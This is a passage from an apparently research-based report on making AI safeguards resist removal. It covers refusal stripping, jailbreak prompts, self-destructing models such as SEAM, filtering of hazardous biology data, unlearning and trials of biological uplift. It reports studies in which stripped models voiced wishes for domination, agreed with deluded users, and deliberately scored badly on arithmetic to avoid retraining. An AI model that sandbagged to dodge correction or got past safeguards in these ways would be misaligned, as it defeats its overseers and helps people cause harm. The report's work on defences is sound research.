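Zhao and Dong call the damage minor. The 32-billion model lost 6 per cent of its score on the graduate-level questions and 8 per cent in mathematics. Guessing would get about a quarter of the graduate-level questions right, and the loss on those questions is 10 per cent if only the score above guessing counts. The losses don't shrink or grow steadily with model size. The mathematics test had only 64 problems, with four attempts at each, so a few problems can move a score by several points.

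*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found a similar pattern in four models that reason at length before answering. After an edit that suppressed refusals, the models generally did worse on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of hard reasoning problems. The paper suggests a "partial entanglement" between refusal and general ability. This is probably the best evidence for an unplanned link between values and usefulness, and it concerns the kind of ability an attacker would most want. But a rough edit can damage a network for reasons unrelated to values. The drop in answer quality in Dombrowski and colleagues' fine-tuned models also suggests that the method used to strip values matters.

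Zhao and Dong did not test programming, so their scores are a poor guide to cyber misuse.

### Why jailbreaks cost more

Much larger losses appear when an attacker gets past a model's refusals with a prompt instead of changing its weights. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss using questions that had known answers but that a model would refuse. In their main experiments, they made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless biology or mathematics questions, got past the refusals in several ways, and compared the accuracy of the answers with the original model's. They excluded refusals, so the measure covers only the quality of the help an attacker received.

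Some prompts reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 per cent. The 70-billion-parameter model normally solved 93.9 per cent of a set of school-level problems, so a 91 per cent reduction on that set leaves it solving about 8 per cent.

However, the model kept most of its accuracy when the researchers trained the refusals away. The loss therefore came from the prompts, which often changed the question or distracted the model, and someone who has the weights doesn't need those prompts. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary refusals, because the researchers had added these refusals themselves shortly beforehand, and a developer's own safety training might be more closely tied to a model's abilities.

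Even the loss of capability from jailbreak prompts may be shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found average losses of 33.1 per cent in Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7 per cent in the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. The paper advises developers not to rely on such losses.

### What else changes in a helpful-only model

Removing refusals changes a model's conduct more than its test scores. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, examined five models that researchers or hobbyists had made compliant: the 32-billion-parameter Jinx model, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model stripped of its refusals, and helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

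Jinx showed the worst emergent misalignment. Its answers to eight questions that researchers use to detect it included suggestions of dangerous or criminal actions, wishes for world domination and, occasionally, invented instructions to "ignore human laws and values". The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave such answers much more rarely, and the wishes in its answers were mostly for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

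Other faults were left over from the original training. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and both it and Jinx often expressed regret about a harmful answer if the user asked about it afterwards. Most of the models also agreed with users who described delusions. Most still helped with harmful requests when given a standing instruction to refuse, although they could follow other standing instructions.

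In the discussion of the study, one of the researchers posted figures showing that a disposition can persist after the refusals that went with it are removed. On questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the original Qwen3.5 model refused 21 per cent of the time and favoured the party 72.5 per cent of the time. The stripped version never refused and favoured the party 96.5 per cent of the time, so stripping had replaced the refusals with slanted answers.

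To find out where the faults came from, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, and many of the same faults appeared. When trained on the same amount of harmless material instead, the models showed no egregious misalignment, so training a model to comply with harmful requests seems to affect the rest of its character.

The researchers then tried to give the models a coherent character that included compliance. They wrote a constitution for a helpful-only model and trained the models on questions about it, with a method similar to Maiya and colleagues' character training. Some versions were also trained on synthetic documents based on the constitution. The new models were less misaligned, rarely expressed regret for their harmful answers, and were better at refusing when a standing instruction told them to. Without such an instruction,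 they still complied with harmful requests at a high rate.

The repair was incomplete, as the models still often agreed with deluded users. Those that had learned from the documents were also more likely to do badly on arithmetic tests on purpose when they read that a good score would lead to retraining. But most of the faults were clearly avoidable. Character training, which developers hope will make a model safer, worked just as well for making a compliant model more orderly.

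### Self-destructing models

Developers could try to tie a model's values to its usefulness more strongly than ordinary training does. Henderson and colleagues made an early attempt with BERT-tiny, a very small language model. They wanted it to recognise people's professions from short biographies but to be useless for recognising their gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" so that recognising gender would not be trivial.

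The researchers trained the model to recognise professions while also training it to resist simulated attempts to teach it to recognise gender. TAR's developers later used a similar method. An attacker who could try 50 combinations of settings then did about as well with this model as with a network that started from random weights, for every amount of data tested. The model remained good at recognising professions. Simulating only 16 steps of an attack gave nearly as much protection, even though the real attacker could take up to 1,000. An older method, which tried to remove information about gender without simulating an attack, had no apparent effect.

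Henderson and colleagues tested a single pair of tasks on a tiny model, and they had to know in advance which task to block. Their "self-destructing" model also did not destroy itself, since an attacker who failed to teach it about gender did not necessarily lose any of its other abilities.

### How SEAM works

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, designed SEAM so that harmful fine-tuning would damage everything else the model can do.

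Their method uses gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights would increase a model's error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for harmless ones. When an attacker takes one small training step on harmful examples, the model's error on harmless examples changes by about

−η · |g_a| · |g_b| · cos(g_a, g_b)

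Here η is the learning rate, |g_a| and |g_b| are the lengths of the gradients, and the cosine measures how closely their directions match, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. Suppose both lengths are 2 and η is 0.01. If the cosine is 0.5, the harmful step reduces the harmless error by 0.02, so the attack slightly improves the model's ordinary work. If the cosine is −0.8, the step increases the harmless error by 0.032, and many such steps could ruin the model.

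SEAM trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible. In simplified form, it minimises

−harm + α · refusal + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

"Harm" is the model's error in predicting harmful answers, and the minus sign means training increases it. An attacker then needs more steps to reduce that error, and each step does more damage. "Refusal" is the model's error in predicting refusals of harmful requests, and keeping it low also stabilises the model. The main experiments set α at 1 and β at 0.01. Finding exactly how the cosine depends on the weights would take too much computation for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by moving the weights slightly and comparing the gradients.

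The formula describes small steps near the released weights. It does not guarantee that the two gradients will stay opposed as the attack moves further away, so support for the method has to come from experiments.

### What SEAM achieved

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B. Before any attack, SEAM lowered the model's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent, and people could still fine-tune it for harmless tasks about as well as before. The attacks trained the model for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples, at five learning rates. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with harmfulness and general ability both out of 100.

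| Learning rate, relative to the weakest attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model became very harmful while losing at most two points of ability, which is more evidence that ordinary training does little to tie a model's harmlessness to its ability. After the strongest attacks, the model trained with SEAM scored close to chance and answered in strings of disconnected words. When Wang and colleagues left the cosine term out of the training, attacks barely affected the model's ability, so that term seems to create the tie.

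SEAM's results were weaker on four newer models. Two of Wang and colleagues' 20 attacks on them succeeded, meaning that harmfulness rose above 10 while ability stayed above 30. One left a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an ability score of 40.4 and a harmfulness score of 17.5, still far below the undefended model's 77.4. SEAM also lowered some newer models' ability more before any attack, taking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 61.5 to 55.2.

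Wang and colleagues report that a ruined model is extremely hard to restore. This matters less if the attacker has an untouched copy, because the failed attempt then wastes only the computing used on it. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks meant to get around the defence, and say SEAM withstood them. But they leave for later work tests on very large models and attacks designed to teach a model one harmful task while preserving its other abilities.

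SEAM also makes a model lose general ability only in response to harmful *training*, so it does not protect against the methods Kuo and colleagues used against it, which involve no fine-tuning.

### Linking malice with incompetence

One participant in an online forum has suggested tying a model's competence to its values much earlier, during pretraining. If developers filled the pretraining text with examples of malicious AI systems that are also incompetent, a model might learn to associate the two traits, and anyone who got it to act maliciously would also make it incompetent. Nobody appears to have tested this.

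Another participant replied that an attacker could ask the model to play a brilliant villain, and that later training on good solutions might break the link. A simpler objection is that a misuser needs the model only to comply, which doesn't require malice. The helpful-only models with a trained character complied with harmful requests while showing little general malice, so they might never play the incompetent villain.

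### Which losses would hinder a misuser

Lost accuracy hinders almost anyone misusing a model, but a small loss matters most in long tasks. Suppose stripping a model's values lowers its accuracy on each step of a task from 99 to 97 per cent. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, its chance of completing five steps falls from 95 to 86 per cent, and its chance of completing 50 falls from 61 to 22 per cent. These invented figures show why a test of single questions could miss damage that an attacker would notice.

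How much this helps depends on how easily the attacker can check the work. At a 22 per cent success rate, a task takes between four and five attempts on average, compared with fewer than two at 61 per cent. Someone writing malicious software can run it, see that it fails and try again with little effort. In laboratory work, each mistake may waste weeks and materials, and the attacker might not know which step went wrong. For a persuasive message, a small loss of reasoning ability may hardly matter.

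There is little direct evidence on long tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 per cent on a task that needed a series of actions. But someone who had a helpful-only model would have no reason to use jailbreak prompts.

A model's tendency to agree too readily with users could hinder some misusers more than a lower test score would. Unskilled attackers need the model to point out flaws that an expert could spot without help, and a model that accepts delusions might accept a bad plan too. The tendency also survived the character training, so it deserves more study as an accidental obstacle to misuse, though nobody should rely on it.

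Most of the other faults would matter less to someone misusing the model. Expressions of regret come after the model has already given the harmful answer. An attacker won't mind that a model ignores instructions to refuse, or that it describes itself inconsistently. The helpful-only models were also colder towards users in distress, which could matter to a fraudster trying to gain a victim's trust, but instructing them to be compassionate partly restored their warmth. Leftover refusals are a nuisance, but further training can reduce them.

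### What a skilled trainer could restore

The bad behavior looks fairly easy to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that light fine-tuning could reverse emergent misalignment caused by training on bad code or advice, but cautions that this may not hold for every kind of misalignment. The helpful-only study went further and gave its models a new character. Doing so takes more skill than removing refusals, so the difficulty might stop an amateur working alone.

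Lost ability could be harder to repair, but the measured losses are small, and they may partly reflect how little effort went into avoiding them. Zhao and Dong describe their method as relatively simple and say they are working on better ones. Some apparent losses may also leave the knowledge in place. A reader's comment on *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes a stripped model that became more likely to repeat popular falsehoods, even though a simple classifier could still find the true answer in its internal activity. If the answer is still there, more training can probably get the model to give it again.

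As with stripping, one skilled trainer could make the repair and share the result with everyone else.

For values to be tied more durably to usefulness, removing them would have to damage the model's knowledge and reasoning so much that repairing the damage would cost nearly as much as training a new model. Broad character might be harder to separate from ability than refusals are, but none of the character studies tested this.

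## Experiments on leaving out or erasing hazardous knowledge

The main alternative to building durable values into a model's weights is to keep hazardous knowledge out of them. Leaving this knowledge out of the training data has worked much better than erasing it afterwards, at least for factual subjects such as virology.

### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on hazardous biology before training. They built a two-stage filter because they had more than 400 million documents to check.

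The filter first checks each document against a list of about 6,000 terms that are common in papers on hazardous biology and rare elsewhere. This check takes almost no computing, and about 92 per cent of documents passed it. A small language model, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then scores the rest, and the filter discards those with high scores. A leaflet that mentions pathogens while telling people to cover their coughs can therefore stay in the training data. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

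The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One learned from unfiltered text. A second learned from text that had passed a "strong filter", which removed every document the word list caught, or 8 to 9 per cent of documents. A third used a "weak filter", which did the same in the main phase of training but in the final phase used the second stage of filtering to keep harmless documents the word list had caught. The models had the same design and training settings, so any difference in what they knew should come from the data.

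### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test used in the safety-gap study. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

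On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading barely changed, although the strong filter lowered the general-knowledge score slightly. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much harmless text hurt performance so little, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

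These were weak models, even for their size. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one scored above 50 per cent on the original biology test, and did not train them to follow instructions. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep a small model from learning particular facts, but much weaker evidence about a large model that can work out facts it wasn't taught.

### Teaching the knowledge back

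In their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the scientific papers that the test questions were based on. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end.

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. After a small amount of the same fine-tuning, this model's score returned to roughly that of the original unfiltered model.

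The attack used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more for very little extra money. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding the right training material. The proxy test's questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to create, and they suggest that gathering good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

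That estimate is rough. The $200,000 also covered test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. The training text consisted of scientific papers, which a trained biologist would know how to find. Truly dangerous material could be harder to get than the harmless papers used in its place, but O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results.

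### What 10,000 steps cost

The computing is cheap. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200, the figure used in the cost argument. The steps took two processors 17 hours, or 34 processor-hours, so the estimate implies a price of about $6 per processor-hour. At $3 per processor-hour, the attack would cost about $100.

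The $200 figure also understates the cost of fully breaking the safeguard by this method, because the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered one when the attack ended. A better method might cost less, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks could get more out of their models. The figure covers recovery only on a proxy test and leaves out the training material, the attacker's time and any failed attempts.

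In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Spending about the same amount on a filtered model a tenth that size did not bring it up to the level of its unfiltered counterpart. But $200 is small compared with any of the budgets in the cost argument, and it will buy more computing each year.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

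A model can use a fact it never learned if the prompt contains it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

This test favors the attacker because each prompt contained exactly the right passage, whereas a real search also returns irrelevant and conflicting material. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can search for a paper can read it without a model, so the uplift is probably limited. That argument works well for a single fact but is weaker for a novice who has found thirty papers and can't understand them, because a capable model can explain and combine them.

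Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models closed much of this gap. Models with both defences resisted answering even when given the abstract, and they also held up better against prompts containing worked examples. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract. As in the earlier experiments on tamper-resistant training, the part of the defence added after pretraining was easy to remove. Without it, a filtered model will use whatever information it is given.

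Durable values could fill this gap if they existed, because a filtered model that still cared about the consequences would decline to explain the thirty papers.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, hoping it would block accurate knowledge. The false documents made the models slightly slower to learn during an attack, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

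### Why erased knowledge comes back sooner

Filtering means training a model from the beginning, which is expensive. Unlearning is cheaper because it starts with a finished model. One of the best-known methods is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which works much like representation noising. In simplified form, it adjusts the weights θ to minimise

‖h(θ, x_f) − u‖² + α · ‖h(θ, x_r) − h(θ₀, x_r)‖²

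Here x_f is text on the subject to forget, x_r is text on everything else, and h is again the network's internal activity. The first term pushes the activity for x_f towards u, a fixed random pattern. The second term keeps the activity for x_r close to what it was under the original weights, θ₀, as part of TAR's retain loss does. α sets how strongly the second term counts relative to the first.

A model treated with RMU can score badly on the hazardous subject, but RMU may only add another shallow safeguard over knowledge the model still has. An attacker then has to remove that safeguard rather than teach the model the subject.

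The best evidence that circuit breaking leaves hazardous knowledge in a model's weights comes from an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text instead of biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the model could answer the biology questions again. The Wikipedia text was unrelated to the biology in the questions, so it could not have taught the model the answers. The biology scores of the models trained on filtered data did not change.

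Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared RMU with filtering the training data. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. RMU at first made a model much worse at predicting medical text than filtering did, but the model's error fell steeply almost as soon as the researchers fine-tuned it on medical papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed two-thirds as many tokens to catch up with an untreated model as a model trained on filtered documents did.

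That is a much smaller advantage for filtering than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, probably partly because the two studies measured different things. Rathi and Radford stopped when the model could predict medical text as well as an untreated one, which a model can do partly by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions.

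### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford's main aim was to improve the filter. Models can learn from very short passages. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep such a passage or discard the whole document.

Their filter instead labels individual tokens. In one version, the model still reads the medical words as context but never learns to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never reads them at all. To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

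slowdown = computing used for the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same error

The slowdown is the filtered model's training time divided by the time an unfiltered model would need to match it on medical text. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, while filtering documents gave about 30. Both slowdowns grew with model size, starting from 61 million parameters.

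The models with token filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. They tended to give repetitive or false answers to ordinary health questions.

The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little the model learned, and restoring the knowledge is far easier than that number suggests. In the fine-tuning attack, the model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as many training tokens as the RMU model, and so about nine times as many as the model trained on filtered documents. An attacker trains on concentrated medical text, whereas medicine is only a small part of ordinary pretraining data.

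Rathi and Radford found that refusals were easier to teach to the model trained with replaced tokens, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might not recognise questions about it. After the same refusal training, this model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering and refusal training can therefore complement each other, but only if the filter is precise.

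This control has limits. The filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer might struggle to make such a model answer questions on neurology but refuse questions on infectious disease. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of the tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text made up for a poor classifier, but it also made the model somewhat worse at everything else.

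### Training against the hazardous data

Filtered-out documents usually go to waste. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of them to make the subject harder to learn later. They first removed the most medical documents from the training data, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps on the rest, they took one step on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, but in the opposite direction:

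θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(θ)

L is the model's error in predicting the medical text, ∇L is its gradient, η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the suppression. This step adds the gradient, which ordinary training subtracts, so the model gets worse at medicine.

Researchers found that this kind of step tended to damage a finished model's other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi found that mixing such steps into pretraining limited the damage, perhaps because the ordinary steps kept repairing it. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how many million tokens this took. RMU does better than filtering alone here because they applied it to a model that already had document filtering.

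| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER withstood about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone did. The model did somewhat worse on biology questions with DETER than with filtering alone, but better than with token filtering.

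The table also helps show how steeply the compute needed for removal rises with model size, a question raised by the cost argument. An attack's compute is roughly proportional to tokens multiplied by model size. Between the smallest and largest models, it grew about 7-fold for document filtering and 49-fold for DETER. In the power law used earlier, this gives a k of about 0.9 for filtering and 1.8 for DETER. The earlier 70-billion-parameter example needed a k of nearly 3.6. DETER's k is about half that, if the trend from four small models holds over a further 70-fold increase in size, which is a lot to assume. Glarou and Jaggi also used weaker suppression on the largest model and trained each model only once.

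The absolute amounts are small, since two million tokens is about as much text as 15 or 20 books, and every method failed within the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran. Medical facts may have taken longer to return than the ability to predict medical prose, because the DETER models stayed worse than the document-filtered ones on medical questions until the end of the longest attacks. By then, however, the token-filtered models had come to match the DETER models on those questions.

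### Why programming and argument are hard to filter out

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. For example, few web pages discuss how a particular virus spreads between animals in a laboratory, and a model trained without those pages can't easily deduce what they contain.

A model learns a general skill such as programming from millions of examples, each contributing a little, so there is no small set of pages that could be left out to remove it. Removing text about hacking would take out some particular tricks, but the model could still read code, notice a mistake and work out what follows from it. A security engineer uses the same ability to find and fix flaws. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as attacking and defending computers.

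The ability to persuade is even harder to remove, because a model can learn to write manipulative messages from speeches, advertisements, novels and letters of apology. Removing all such text from the training data would leave a model that could barely write.

Filtering also does little to prevent harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text with toxic material removed, and these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better than unfiltered models. They hypothesise that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text, because neither requires exact knowledge. This fits a pattern that Casper and colleagues found across several studies, in which filtering worked for whole fields of science or engineering but failed for tendencies such as toxicity.

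Filtering has worked poorly on some narrow scientific topics too. Casper and colleagues also cite a test by Wallace and colleagues (2025) in which one form of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Developers seldom publish how they filtered or how much, so it is hard to know whether the method failed or the company applied it too lightly.

### Knowledge removal and durable values on the same terms

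The two approaches fail in different places.

| | Leaving the knowledge out | Durable values |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning withstood | 10,000 steps in a test by the filter's developers, with recovery incomplete | Several hundred steps for the best defences in outside tests |
| Cost to legitimate users | Less help in the filtered subject and a little less in its neighbours | From almost nothing for trait training to large losses of ability for TAR |
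| Needs a separable body of facts | Yes | No |
| Hazardous text supplied in the prompt | Little protection | Some protection until an attacker removes the values |
| Better reasoning from neighbouring knowledge | Likely to weaken it | Unaffected until an attacker removes the values |

Knowledge removal has better evidence of resisting fine-tuning than trained values do. The comparison is not quite fair, because the filter's developers produced the 10,000-step result, and other defences have tended to look worse when outsiders tested them. But filtering has an advantage that doesn't depend on any particular test, which is that an attacker needs virology data to teach the model virology, whereas a handful of examples of almost any kind can train a model to comply.

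Other people may also be less likely to restore a model's missing hazardous knowledge and share the result than to do the same with a model whose refusals they removed. Hobbyists who dislike refusals have a reason to remove them, but few people are annoyed that a model knows too little about dangerous viruses. Some legitimate biologists would be, though, and if they retrained a model and posted it for colleagues, it would be just as useful to an attacker.

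Filtering hinders those biologists more than giving the model good values does. A model with good values may help a vaccine researcher who explains why she needs hazardous information, but a filtered model lacks that information, whatever her reasons. She can give the model the relevant papers or fine-tune it on them, but an attacker can get past the filter in the same way. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has other options. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing material, and Rathi and Radford suggest offering them a second, unfiltered model.

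Better reasoning is probably the most serious long-term threat to filtering. A model that knows a lot of ordinary biology may reconstruct some of what the filter removed, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* predicts that larger models will be better at this. Larger models also learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip through the filter could be enough to teach them the hazardous material. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become more effective as models grow and then, past some size, less effective. None of their models had more than 1.8 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether this happens.

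The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA instead of language, left data on dangerous pathogens out of its training. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such models and that common techniques can recover it. Related organisms have similar genes, so a model trained on thousands of harmless genomes may learn a good deal about the dangerous ones left out. Knowledge in language models is less regular, but the same could happen wherever the missing facts follow from the ones that remain.

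## Trials and capability tests in biology, cyber attack and persuasion

Developers can keep a model from learning some hazardous biology by filtering its training data, but they cannot filter out the ability to program or persuade. Durable refusals could in principle cover all three domains, since a model can decline any request it recognises as harmful. Even if nobody could remove these refusals, they would prevent much more harm in some domains than in others.

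A rough formula for the benefit of a refusal that holds is

harm prevented ≈ n × Δp × q × h

- n is the number of people who would use a model's help in an attack.
- Δp is how much that help raises each person's chance of succeeding.
- q is the share of harmful requests that the model recognises and refuses.
- h is the harm from one successful attack, after society has repaired what it can.

Δp measures uplift and depends on what else the attacker needs, because good advice is little help to someone who can't get the materials. The formula omits the burden that refusals place on legitimate users, which rises when harmful and legitimate requests look alike.

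### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on biological uplift comes from a randomised trial in which participants did real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 76 participants access to the internet alone, and 77 access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

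The participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each task had a goal but no instructions, and they could try it as often as they liked. Three of the tasks formed a core series that modelled how someone would make a virus from its known genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates, called the risk ratio, is 0.79, where 1 would mean that the models made no difference. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between. With only nine completions in total, the trial could not show whether the models helped or hindered.

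Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. If 66 in every 1,000 novices could finish with the internet alone, about 87 could finish with access to models. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it is less trustworthy than a planned test.

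People with models tended to get further. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn such partial progress into success.

The models ran without their providers' safety classifiers, and the tasks were ordinary laboratory work that models had little reason to refuse. The trial therefore comes fairly close to measuring how much a model without safeguards would have helped in mid-2025.

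### Why the models didn't help more

Uplift should grow as models improve if the novices failed because the models gave bad advice, but it might change little if the novices failed because they lacked practical skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio that supports the second explanation. In one task, 60 people with access to models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of the requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage might therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

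The 41 per cent figure may be too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, wrong advice clearly held many participants back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The current uplift could therefore be well above the trial's estimate, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using these newer models.

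Written tests also suggest that novices don't get the full benefit of a model's abilities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on difficult questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent, biology novices using models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap between the novices and the models working alone, but some of it probably comes from people asking the wrong question or rejecting the right answer.

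The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, makes the stronger claim that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of their reach. This is hard to reconcile with the randomised trial, which is better evidence because the announcement gives no success rates.

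Newer models still have trouble with research judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked them what experiment to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria for a good answer. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. Each agent tried each task only once, and the tasks came from a company that works in this field. Choosing the next experiment in original research is harder than following an established procedure, so the low scores offer limited reassurance about known pathogens.

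### Who would gain from biological help

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors, though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is the company's assessment rather than a trial result.

Together, the statement and the trial raise doubts about how much durable values reduce misuse. Making refusals hard to remove mainly stops people with little money or skill, and the trial found little uplift for them. The actors who may gain most from the model are also best able to remove its refusals. Durable refusals would probably matter most for people in between, such as a trained biologist who works alone and knows nothing about machine learning. No published trial seems to have measured uplift for that group.

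A biological attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and a way to spread the agent. Participants in the trial had free use of a laboratory. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist interviewed by Hindustan Times, stresses that making a virus is much harder than it sounds on paper. According to the article, working out why a delicate experiment failed is a skill people can't learn from textbooks alone, although models are beginning to help with it.

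A model can recognise some harmful requests in biology because requests about dangerous pathogens often use distinctive vocabulary, which O'Brien and colleagues' filter also relied on. Requests about individual steps are much harder to judge. Every task in the trial was one that legitimate laboratories perform, and a patient attacker could ask about each without mentioning a dangerous virus. People have already used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

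Few people want to start an epidemic, and fewer could do it, even with help. But nobody can undo the release of a virus once it is spreading between people, and vaccines and treatments arrive after much of the damage is done.

### Simulated network attacks

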